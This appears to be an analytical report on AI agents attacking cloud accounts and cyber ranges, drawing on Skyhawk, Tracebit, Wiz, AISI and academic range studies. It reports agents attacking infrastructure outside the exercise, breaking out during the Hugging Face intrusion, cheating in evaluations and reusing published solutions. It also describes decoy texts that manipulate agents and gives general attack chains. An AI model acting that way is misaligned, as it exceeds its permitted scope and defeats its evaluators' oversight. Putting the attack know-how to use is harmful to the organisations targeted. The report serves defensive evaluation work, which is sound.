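Software from the security company Skyhawk reportedly took over a customer's AWS organization by combining legitimate permissions, without anyone having planted weaknesses for it to find. *Skyhawk AI Red Team seizes AWS organisation in seconds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the customer was a financial services company and that the software started from a low-privilege role in the customer's production environment. Skyhawk says the customer's security product showed no critical findings and a conventional map of the account's permissions showed no route to full control, but its software found one and completed it in seconds. According to Expert Insights, the takeover raised no alert.

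Readers can't check much of Skyhawk's account of its own product, because the coverage doesn't name the customer or describe the individual steps. It also omits how many other customers' accounts the software tried and failed to take over. Skyhawk calls the exercise a simulation, so the software may have carried out every step or only determined that it could. A language model usually needs at least a few seconds to choose each action, so "seconds" may not include the time spent finding the path.

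Whether Skyhawk is right that nothing was misconfigured depends on the definition of "misconfigured". Somebody had chosen each setting deliberately, but the customer presumably didn't intend the combination to let a low-privilege role control the whole organization, so it was a misconfiguration in the broad sense.

The permission map's failure also doesn't show that finding the path required a language model. Hu and Khurshid's TAC used an ordinary graph search to find long paths that existing tools had missed, so Skyhawk's customer may simply have had a poor map. Skyhawk's claim is still believable, since AISI's agents found something similar.

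### Hundreds of runs in a simulated company

AISI, Unit 42 and Skyhawk each describe one main success. Tracebit, which sells decoys that alert companies to intruders, completed 773 agent runs in AWS with seven models for *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026). Each agent had a low-privilege AWS identity and two hours. A run counted as a success if the agent achieved at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining greater permissions.

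Tracebit had planted the weaknesses. It later wrote that each environment in its range has around 300 resources, and that the most complex one imitates a pharmaceutical company, with several routes to sensitive data and clues that lead to them. In the October study, even the baseline version had ordinary decoys that raised an alarm when an agent touched them, but the alarms didn't stop the agent.

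In the baseline, 70 of 71 runs reached an objective, 41 of them within five minutes. Because nearly every run succeeded, the test can hardly be used to distinguish a good attacker from an excellent one. That matters less here because Tracebit wanted to measure how much its new decoys and traps would lower the success rate.

Full control of an account is a harder goal. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports an earlier Tracebit study with five models and 152 runs. Without the new defense, agents completed some kind of attack in 91% of runs and gained administrator access in 57%. In 36% of runs, they gained administrator access and also set up a lasting way to return. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of its undefended runs.

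The defense in that study was a short text planted in a decoy secret. The text was likely to trigger a model's safety rules and make it refuse to continue. The defense reduced the share of runs in which agents gained administrator access from 57% to 5%, and Opus 4.8 never gained it. An attacker could get around the defense by using a model without such rules.

The October study relied on deception instead. One trap, a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys, reduced successful runs among four of the models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. With nine traps at once, the seven models succeeded in 13 of 70 runs, but OpenAI's Astra had eight of those successes in its ten runs. Ten runs per model is too few for a precise comparison, though Tracebit also says that more capable models are harder to deceive.

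Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports an improvement of up to 91%, based on the fall in the average number of objectives reached per run from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that reached any objective fell from 99% to 19%. This second measure matters because losing a customer database harms a company even if the attacker misses other targets.

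Tracebit excluded refusals, technical failures and runs that a model's provider blocked, so its results cover only agents that were willing and able to attack. Other tests include refusals, which can make a capable model score poorly. In the six Kubernetes scenarios in raesene's *Pentest Tests*, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 every time and Claude Fable 5 refused every time, so both scored zero. Those scores don't measure what either model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

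Automatic scoring can also be wrong. In raesene's test, the software counted two attempts by the model Kimi K2.7 Code as successes because the expected text appeared in its reasoning or search terms, but both attempts had run out of time. Tracebit's scoring code missed some attacks that agents had completed. Some agents in Tracebit's test also identified the AWS environment as fake, and some found access that earlier agents had left behind. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

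### Cloud scores beside other categories

*Cyber Model Arena*, a public benchmark from the cloud security company Wiz, scores cloud attacks separately from other kinds. In its 23 cloud tasks, an agent must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting misconfigurations in setups that resemble AWS, Azure, Google Cloud or Kubernetes. The agent gets only the task instructions and faces no defenders. It makes three separate attempts at each task, each limited to 1,000 seconds, in a container cut off from outside resources.

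Wiz tests each model together with a harness, the software that lets it run commands and read the results. By mid-November 2026, Wiz had published results for 57 combinations. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved on a single attempt, with medians calculated from Wiz's scores.

| Category | Tasks | Gemini 4 Argon with Antigravity | Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | Median of 57 combinations |
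|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in code | 221 | 65% | 55% | 37% |
| Programming interfaces | 54 | 87% | 84% | 78% |
| Websites | 29 | 69% | 82% | 68% |
| Cloud | 23 | 87% | 64% | 57% |

Every combination of model and harness did better on cloud tasks than on flaws in code, but none did better on cloud tasks than on programming interfaces, although Gemini 4 Argon tied. These gaps partly reflect how hard Wiz made each set of tasks, so it is safer to compare agents within a category. Even then, small differences mean little. With three attempts at each of 23 tasks, the model that scored 87% succeeded in 60 of 69 attempts, and its 83% with a simpler harness was only three fewer successes.

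The harness made a bigger difference for Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 57% of the cloud tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 46% with the simpler harness. A model's cloud score can therefore be misleading if the harness isn't named.

Scores seem to have risen quickly. Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, which tested older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, described cloud exploitation as "still out of reach". According to Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, that first version counted the best of three attempts and set no time limit per task. The newer scores come from single attempts with a time limit, so the improvement is probably real unless Wiz made the cloud tasks easier.

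Wiz took the cloud tasks from its own hacking competitions. Agents are cut off from outside resources, so they can't look up solutions during the test, but a model may have read some during training. Google, whose models hold the top three places overall, agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. Wiz scores the answers by fixed rules, which leaves less room for favouritism than human judging, but it still chooses the tasks.

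A larger benchmark would make the scores more precise. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) offers more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments that anyone can set up in a test account, attack and remove. Researchers could test agents on all of them under the same conditions. The environments are public, so future models may learn these solutions too.

### Do programmable interfaces suit language models?

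Unit 42 gives four reasons to expect AI agents to do well in clouds. The agents can carry out any action through a programming interface, look up which resources and permissions exist, and search a complicated account more systematically than a person would. Once they have valid credentials, they also look like legitimate users.

Zealot's attack illustrates the first two reasons. The agent sent a request, got a clear refusal in text, and tried another request. It didn't have to find a button on a screen or guess whether an action had worked. The loops that Unit 42 describes in detail came from scanning a network, where an agent gets less help deciding what matters.

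Wiz's scores give some support to the idea that a convenient interface helps agents. Agents have to send requests and interpret replies in both the cloud and the programming-interface tasks, and they do better on both than on finding flaws in code. But typical agents also do better on websites than on clouds, so a convenient interface can't fully explain the scores. Isolating its effect would require giving the same agent the same weaknesses through both the programming interface and a web console designed for people, which none of these tests did.

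Attacks can also be unreliable even when agents have a convenient interface. In a set of web challenges reported by SC Media, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs on three tasks, one of which involved getting credentials from Amazon's metadata service. The researchers still considered these tasks solved, because a run cost about $2 and an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent runs is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). The researchers also thought that so few attempts were unlikely to set off alarms, but that depends on the monitoring. AISI's better monitoring system detected repeated attempts to take on credentials.

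Longer attacks require an agent to remember what it has found. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of credentials, sessions and routes between stages. Clear replies from a cloud are little help if the agent has forgotten which key opens which account. Zealot's shared record is one way to address this. Newer agents may have less of this problem, since a review of published studies will include many older models. AISI's agent did manage five steps.

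An agent's ability to look up information about a cloud environment can also work against the agent. Tracebit's fake report worked because agents look for documents that explain an unfamiliar account and tend to believe them. A defender who writes convincing documents can steer such an agent away from the real data.

Unit 42's point about legitimate credentials is only partly right. AISI's basic alerting system missed its agent completely, but an agent that searches everything will also find decoys. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of ARTEX, the attack framework that Google discussed in its report on real intruders. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. In an earlier Tracebit study of ten models, the best models took their first critical action after an average of 14 minutes, and according to Cox, decoys gave defenders a head start of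 about eight minutes. A company can use that time only if a person or program is ready to cut off the stolen identity.

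## What do the cyber ranges used to test AI attackers contain?

The agents in the previous section mostly attacked cloud accounts or imitations of them, but some of the best-known results on AI attackers come from cyber ranges that imitate a company's own network. Checking each range for the same features helps show how much of the cloud evidence it could reproduce: computers (hosts), a directory such as Active Directory, a control plane the agent can use, a link between an on-premises directory and the cloud, and the four weaknesses this report began with.

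Published descriptions of these ranges vary a lot in detail, and some builders keep their scenarios confidential, so a range may have features that its description doesn't mention.

### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the range has about 20 hosts in four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

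*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, in 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from one machine to another, and do some reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).

AISI's posts about the range don't mention a directory, a cloud account or a link between the two, but they point to a research paper with a fuller description. Credential theft is closest to the four weaknesses, although a stolen password for a company server isn't the same as a cloud access key.

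In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts.

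The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results from the hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't deliberately build a route for attackers into it.

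GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A common objection to ranges is that agents succeed because the builders made sure a path existed. That objection applies much less to Zero Energy than to Unit 42's Zealot test. Still, nobody was defending the Zero Energy network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them.

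### OpenAI's Azure scenario

In August 2025, OpenAI studied how much harm somebody could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe five ranges they used for this. One of them, Azure SSRF, requires the agent to change a cloud setting:

1. The agent exploits a badly written web server.
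2. The server exposes valid Azure credentials.
3. The agent uses the credentials to change a network rule.
4. The new rule lets the agent reach a machine that it couldn't reach before.

"SSRF" is server-side request forgery, the type of flaw that exposed a role's credentials in AWS's web application example. A web server seldom needs permission to change network rules, so if the credentials belonged to the server, its identity was probably over-privileged. The description doesn't specify whose credentials they were or whether they were temporary.

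Wallace and colleagues rate this scenario easy because it needs little planning. The main difficulties are finding the flaw and realizing that the Azure credentials are the best way forward. Another range, Basic C2, also uses Azure network rules, but mainly to make it hard for the agent to set up a channel to control an isolated machine. The remaining three ranges involve an online shop with leaked credentials, a small network where the agent must gain greater privileges on a machine, and a chain of weaknesses that the agent exploits partly by tampering with shared content.

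Every model, including o3 (OpenAI's strongest comparison model in the study), scored zero on all five ranges unless it received hints. The models did no better on the scenarios without a cloud step, so the zeros don't show that Azure was especially hard for them. Wallace and colleagues mostly saw general problems, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with tools and giving up too early. They expected a security professional to solve all five ranges but didn't test any professionals.

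The scores of zero are also out of date. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of tests that require a complete attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also much newer than o3, scored 27%. CyScenarioBench is a different test from the Azure scenario, so these results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on that scenario, but a score of zero would now be surprising.

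### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of ranges that other researchers can download and run. The set contains eight imitation company networks, each with 15 to 23 internal hosts, for a total of 156. Of these hosts, 43 are part of an attack route and the other 113 are decoys. An agent can therefore waste a lot of time on machines that don't advance its attack, as a human intruder could in a real company.

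The networks include wikis, AI applications and systems for building and testing code. Some have antivirus software or decoy services that raise an alarm. In a few, an AI system defends the network by reacting to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Some machines restart during the test, so the agent has to set up a way to get back in.

Liu and colleagues say that they don't evaluate attacks on cloud permissions or on Windows domains, the networks that Active Directory manages. This is much stronger evidence of a gap than if they hadn't mentioned these attacks. A separate part of the benchmark tests attacks on web applications and includes 12 request forgery flaws. But Liu and colleagues run everything locally, where there is no metadata service for an attacker to reach through such a flaw unless somebody adds an imitation.

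GPT-5.5 did best on the internal networks, reaching 31.7% of the targets on average, or 46.3% with detailed hints about the weaknesses. Each attempt was limited to 500 steps and two hours. On The Last Ones, AISI instead allowed up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per run. GPT-5.5's scores on the internal networks and The Last Ones therefore aren't directly comparable.

One failure in this test resembles a common way for cloud keys to leak. The agents broke into a Confluence wiki server and were supposed to search it for credentials to the company's code store, but they didn't search systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. GitGuardian's figures showed that real companies also leak keys through tools such as Confluence.

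### Ranges with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested agents on three groups of ranges and added AI defenders to some of them.

Two ranges came from Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking exercises. Dante has 15 machines, including servers that run Active Directory, and P.O.O. has two Windows machines in an Active Directory network. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five targets in P.O.O. in 77 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best valid result on Dante, capturing 14 of 27 targets. Another run captured 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions.

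The second group, MHBench, consists of eight networks with two to 30 hosts each. In the largest, Opus 4.6 captured 20 of 30 targets by chaining familiar weaknesses. It used a known flaw to take control of the account that ran each web server. That account had full administrator rights and a default password, and its folder held login keys for employees' machines. The administrator rights and login keys are on-premises versions of excess permissions and long-lived keys in the cloud.

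The last two scenarios came from CYBER RANGES, which runs exercises for military, government and business clients. One imitates a technology company with about 20 hosts and an Active Directory domain of 22 user accounts. In just over four hours, Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered. It used default and reused passwords and the company's own administration tools, without exploiting a software flaw.

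Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then gave an AI defender a 30-minute head start in the same network. The defender changed every password in the domain but left default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands. The attacker found a new administrator password in those records and took over the domain, although it needed 12 hours and compromised only six hosts.

The other scenario has two organizations, each with its own Active Directory. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 took over both directories in about 48 hours spread over several sessions. With a defender, it compromised no hosts in two runs, but both runs lasted less than seven hours, so this comparison may overstate the defender's effect. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which Opus 4.6 compromised three hosts in about four hours.

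### What each range is known to contain

SpecterOps, a security company, also builds ranges for testing AI and helped design and build AISI's. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios based on attacks that the company's staff have carried out for clients. It mentions cloud attacks only for a separate product that trains human security teams. SpecterOps also makes custom AI ranges, so a client could presumably ask for one with a cloud account.

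AISI has published a separate technical report on Zero Energy, and the table covers the other ranges. "Not disclosed" means the description doesn't mention the feature.

| Range | Hosts | Directory | Cloud control plane | Hybrid link | Related weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 | Not in AISI's posts | Not in AISI's posts | Not in AISI's posts | Credentials the agent can steal |
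| OpenAI's Azure SSRF | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes: the agent changes a network rule | Not disclosed | Exposed cloud credentials, perhaps over-privileged |
| OpenAI's other four ranges | Several in one, otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed | Azure network rules in one, as an obstacle | Not disclosed | Leaked credentials in one |
| AgentCyberRange | 156 in eight ranges | No attacks on Windows domains | No attacks on cloud permissions | Not disclosed | Exposed and reused credentials |
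| Hack The Box labs | 15 and 2 | Active Directory | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reused credentials in Dante |
| MHBench | 2 to 30 in each range | Not disclosed | Not disclosed as a target | Not disclosed | Excess local rights and stored login keys |
| CYBER RANGES scenarios | About 20 and 15 | Active Directory in both | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Default, reused or shared passwords |
| SpecterOps' AI ranges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

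Azure SSRF is the only range in the table known to require an attack through a cloud provider's control plane. No range in the table is known to include a public storage bucket or a link between Active Directory and a cloud directory. Several ranges include excess permissions and neglected credentials, but mostly in forms found on a company's own servers.

### Why company networks are so common

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute wanted to move beyond capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text. Most of these challenges used a few Linux containers on a network where every machine could reach every other. They rarely included Windows, serious monitoring or long periods of exploring machines that turn out to be useless.

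AISI chose to buy or rent powerful physical servers and run many virtual machines on them. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. This setup gave AISI close control over the network and let it run software with known flaws fairly safely. AISI had also considered adding firewalls and separate network sections to its existing containers, but it would still have had trouble running Windows and realistic monitoring.

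These are good reasons for the design, but the design favors systems that a researcher can install. AISI can put a real copy of Active Directory in a range, but Entra ID and the AWS permission system run in the providers' data centers, and customers can only send requests to these services. A range on AISI's servers could therefore only imitate them or connect to a real cloud account.

People who can build good ranges are also scarce. Ghanem suggests that few such ranges exist because these people are busy defending real systems. Many existing ranges were designed to train people, often in one narrow skill. Researchers who adapt these ranges will end up with the kinds of network the ranges already imitate. SpecterOps' emphasis on techniques from its past client work may have a similar effect.

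Attacks on company networks are also easy to score. Liu and colleagues check for a marker file on each host, and a file in a protected folder shows that the agent gained full control. A cloud attack, however, may not involve taking over any host. In the section on permissions, Maya's route to the payroll files requires only a change to a program, so a count of compromised machines would not include it. A cloud range could check whether the agent had read a particular file or gained a particular permission, as Tracebit did with its nine objectives.

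### Real cloud accounts and imitations

Researchers who want a cloud control plane can rent a real cloud account or use software that imitates the control plane. Both options have drawbacks compared with running virtual machines on their own servers.

| | Own servers | Real cloud account | Imitation of a cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly hardware and setup | Charges for what each run uses | Little per run, but work to build and update |
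| Resetting | Restore saved machines | Delete and rebuild, or use a new account | Restart from a saved state |
| Fidelity | Real operating systems and Active Directory | Real permission checks | Only the behavior its makers copied |
| Containment | Researchers can disconnect it | The agent must reach the provider's services | Researchers can disconnect it |

#### Cost

In many tests, cloud charges may matter less than model fees. AISI reports that a full run of The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 in model fees. A test account with many users and roles but few running machines could be cheap by comparison. The bigger risk is that an agent gains administrator access and rents expensive machines, as the intruder in Sysdig's case did at about $33 an hour. One such machine left running unnoticed for a day would cost nearly $800, so researchers need spending alerts and limits on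 what the account can create.

#### Resetting

Virtual machines are easy to reset because researchers can save their state and restore it. Cloud accounts are harder to reset because an agent may create users, keys and small programs in services the researchers didn't expect it to touch, and a cleanup script has to find them all. In Tracebit's study, some agents found access that earlier agents had left behind. Such a run is a poor measure of the later agent's skill because an earlier agent has already done part of the work.

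Giving every run a new account avoids most of this but requires creating and closing hundreds of accounts. Some cloud resources also remain after deletion. Azure, for example, keeps deleted encryption keys recoverable for 90 days, which helps a company recover from an attack but makes it harder to reset the range completely.

#### Fidelity

A real account applies the provider's permission rules, including odd ones such as AWS's exception for bucket policies that name a user directly. A simulated account without this exception would deny a request that AWS would allow, so an agent could fail the test with an attack that works in practice. If the simulation instead allowed requests that AWS denies, an agent could pass with an attack that AWS would stop.

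A test environment can have realistic permission checks and still be unrealistic in other ways. For example, a test account may have no employees, customers or years of forgotten projects. Some of Tracebit's agents identified their AWS environment as fake, although its control plane was real. AISI's test was more realistic because it used a staging copy of AISI's own platform, which people had built for real work.

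An imitation cloud can still be good enough for a narrow test. To test whether an agent recognizes a dangerous combination of permissions, for example, the software only has to apply the relevant rules correctly. Researchers could run the test hundreds of times in the imitation, then check the successful attacks in a real cloud account.

#### Containment

Containing the agent is probably the hardest part of testing in a real cloud account. The agent has to contact the provider's control plane at addresses that many customers share, so a list of approved addresses can't confine it to the test account. The intruder in Sysdig's case tried to take on roles in accounts whose numbers were apparently invented. An agent that did this during a test could attack a real company, so researchers would also need rules limiting which accounts it can reach.

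Some cyber tests have allowed much wider internet access than this. AISI reported concerning behavior by models that accessed the real GitHub website during an evaluation. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which it calls common practice in such evaluations, so the models hadn't escaped from their test environment. In a more serious case, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, agents did break out.

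Hosting a range on private servers doesn't by itself keep agents inside the exercise. MHBench runs on OpenStack, software for running a private cloud, which has its own control plane. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that when agents got stuck, they sometimes began attacking the OpenStack platform, the management network or the defender's machine. The researchers had to tell the agents explicitly to stay within the exercise. Instructions help, but technical barriers are safer because an agent may ignore an instruction or misunderstand where the exercise ends.

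### A cloud attack staged for security products

A test of security products shows that a staged attack can include both a company network and a real cloud. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, runs yearly evaluations in which it imitates known attackers so that vendors can show what their products detect. *Game of clones*, by Thompson and McIntyre, describes the 2025 evaluation from the perspective of Sophos, a participating security company.

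One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for attacking large companies:

1. An employee followed a link in a fake email and signed in, which gave the attacker a password and a valid session.
2. The attacker used the session to reach a company machine and explore its Active Directory.
3. The company's sign-in system also gave access to AWS, and nobody had to approve the AWS login with a second factor.
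4. The attacker looked through users, buckets and machines, then created a new AWS user with administrator rights.
5. They obtained a token for the company's code store from the AWS service that held its secrets.
6. They gathered files in a storage bucket and copied them to a bucket in another AWS account.

This scenario has several features that are missing or undisclosed in the AI ranges: an Active Directory domain, a real control plane, and a sign-in link that gives access to AWS. The employee's role could also create an administrator, which few employees need to do. The scenario doesn't include a public bucket, and its sign-in link differs from the synchronization between Active Directory and Entra ID that Storm-0501 exploited.

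Thompson and McIntyre point out that the company network's "on-premises" machines also ran in AWS, in the same organization as the cloud machines, which they call atypical. The attacker could therefore use an AWS management service to run commands on the supposedly local Windows machines. In a company with its own servers, this would work only if the company had connected them to that service. Running these machines in AWS may make the range easier to build, but it also gives the attacker a shortcut that wouldn't exist at many real companies.

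Several vendors take part each year, so MITRE presumably has to stage an attack like this more than once. A repeatable AI test in a similar environment should therefore be possible. But MITRE chose the attacker's steps in advance to see which ones the vendors' products would detect. In an AI test, the agent would have to choose its own steps, and the testers would have to check what it achieved and remove whatever it created.

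## Do on-premises ranges give a misleading picture of AI attackers?

Range scores can mislead anyone who treats them as the chance of breaking into a real organization. They are a better guide to which of two models is the stronger attacker. The case against the ranges has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organizations keep much of what attackers want in the cloud.
2. Stealing it from there takes different steps from stealing it from a company's own network.
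3. The ranges leave those steps out.
4. An agent's skill at the steps in a range is a poor guide to its skill at the missing ones.
5. Range scores therefore mispredict how often AI attackers would succeed against real organizations.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because an on-premises range could still identify which AI attackers are good at attacking cloud systems.

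Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that a leading AI model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network. In the consultancy's index, the attacker's objective is typically control of an Active Directory domain. An agent can achieve that without ever dealing with a cloud permission, so the index alone doesn't support a conclusion about clouds. The report also cites the Hugging Face intrusion, which did involve a cloud and is better evidence for the general claim.

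### How much of value is in the cloud?

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI's Zero Energy range is entirely on-premises, with no cloud identity provider, no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. AISI concedes that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today" because most organizations rely on cloud services for identity, security and other work.

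AISI built the range, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. But its statement is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it concerns which services organizations use, not where they keep their most valuable systems. A manufacturer might use Microsoft 365 for email but keep its designs on a server in the factory. The thefts from Snowflake's customers show that some very valuable data is in the cloud, but not what share. We can't find that share by counting cloud customers either, because which data is valuable depends on what attackers want.

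Most of the well-known company-network ranges, including Zero Energy, do leave out cloud identity and storage steps. However, Wiz, Tracebit and others test AI agents on cloud tasks.

### How the steps differ

| Task | On a company's own network | In a cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scan addresses and work out what each machine does | Ask the control plane for a list |
| Gaining access | Crack or relay passwords, or exploit a flaw | Take on a role, create a key or change a program |
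| Avoiding detection | Get past the software that watches each machine | Make requests that look normal in the activity log |

Scanning gives an agent a lot of partial information to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit, whereas an experienced tester would have decided which ones looked promising. In a cloud account, one request can return the names of all the buckets, but only if the stolen identity has permission to list them. Otherwise the agent has to guess their names, and its failed requests may show up in the activity log.

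An attacker cracks a password by testing guesses against a stolen hash until one matches. An attacker relays a sign-in by passing a user's attempt to another machine while it is in progress, and that machine then treats the attacker as the user. This kind of knowledge is useful in Zero Energy, where the goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research division's domain. Zorz reports that the models drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. Much of this would be useless for taking on an AWS role, which has no password to crack. The attacker instead needs a combination of permissions that AWS will accept, like the one that let Maya reach the payroll files.

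Detection also works differently in the cloud. In AgentCyberRange, when antivirus software deleted a program that an agent had planted on a server, the agent could alter the program and quickly get back in. Altering a program doesn't help against a cloud activity log, because an intruder who creates a new user with a stolen key runs no malicious program. Microsoft makes a similar point about firewalls: when attackers abuse cloud sign-ins, only ordinary encrypted traffic to a trusted identity provider appears on the network. The activity log records what the intruder did, but somebody has to tell it apart from an administrator's normal work.

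### Which skills carry over?

Skill at planning an attack probably carries over from on-premises ranges to the cloud. AISI writes that the five-step attack on its own AWS platform required skills similar to those its ranges test, because the agent had to combine several independent techniques. This is AISI's impression, though, and it didn't compare the same models' scores in the two settings.

Finding and reusing credentials is another general skill. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. An agent that searches a wiki for a server password can also search it for an AWS key.

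Some bad habits would carry over as well. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, ran two agent tools, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a training network with 46 machines. Neither managed to spread through the network. The researchers compared the agents' decisions with what they thought a skilled tester would have done, and found three differences:

- An agent dismissed an attack because the software's version number looked wrong, where a tester would have tried it.
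- Agents searched too narrowly, for example by scanning only one section of the network.
- An agent repeated its whole break-in each time its connection dropped, where a tester would first have made the connection stable.

Each of these habits probably has an equivalent in the cloud. An agent might treat a role as inaccessible without trying to use it, search one account when the company has several, or let its temporary credentials expire before it has another way in. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may no longer have these habits, but a model without them should do better both on-premises and in the cloud.

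Scores on different kinds of test give some idea of how general the skill is. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness on web applications and on internal networks:

| Model | Web applications | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
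| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The models rank in the same order on web applications and internal networks, apart from a tie on web applications. But GPT-5.5 only narrowly beat Opus 4.7 on web applications, while it scored more than twice as high on internal networks.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its test suites. On one suite that uses real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Rankings are less reliable when models are close in ability. In Wiz's results, Gemini 4 Argon did better than Claude Opus 5 on cloud tasks and worse on websites, although the models used different harnesses.

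The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says one can't tell from such results whether a model lacked the technical skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long attack going. The cause matters because poor planning would probably also hold GLM-5.2 back in a cloud, while trouble with one Windows feature would not.

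Even among on-premises ranges, an agent's score on one is a weak guide to its score on another. The best agents took over nearly everything in some of AgentCyberRange's eight networks but never got past the entry point in others. Part of the problem is that each range represents only one company, and adding a cloud account wouldn't change that.

### Active Directory is still worth testing

Active Directory could still be common even though, as AISI remarks, fully on-premises networks are unusual. A company can use Entra ID for email and still run Active Directory for its office computers, as Storm-0501's victims did. An agent's skill with Windows networks is directly relevant to a company like that.

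Zero Energy is also relevant to attacks that end in the cloud. An agent that solves it obtains a secret that gives it administrative control of a domain, which is roughly the access Storm-0501 had when it moved to the cloud in 2025. The group's remaining steps, such as resetting a cloud administrator's password, look easier than what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy. But sign-in rules blocked the group in the first cloud directory it tried, and Zero Energy doesn't test how an agent would deal with such rules.

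### Why the error could run either way

Cloud environments may be easier for AI agents to attack than on-premises networks. The control plane returns text, and many accounts have old keys and permissions they don't need. An agent that gets stuck on a hardened Windows server might do well in a cloud account if it has a leaked key and a list of roles.

Weaker models may also do better in practice than a hard range suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, yet agents using it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A stronger model did most of the work in that intrusion, so this is only weak evidence. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attackers often used cheap open models.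 Zero Energy required original security research, which attackers evidently don't need against many real victims.

Clouds may, however, be better guarded than on-premises networks. The Australian government's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) suggests that organizations consider cloud software for internet-facing services, because a good provider fixes flaws quickly. This protects customers from flaws in the provider's software, but not from roles to which they have given too many permissions. The control plane can also record an intruder's requests in one place, which makes an attack easier to reconstruct and, if someone is monitoring the records, easier to stop.

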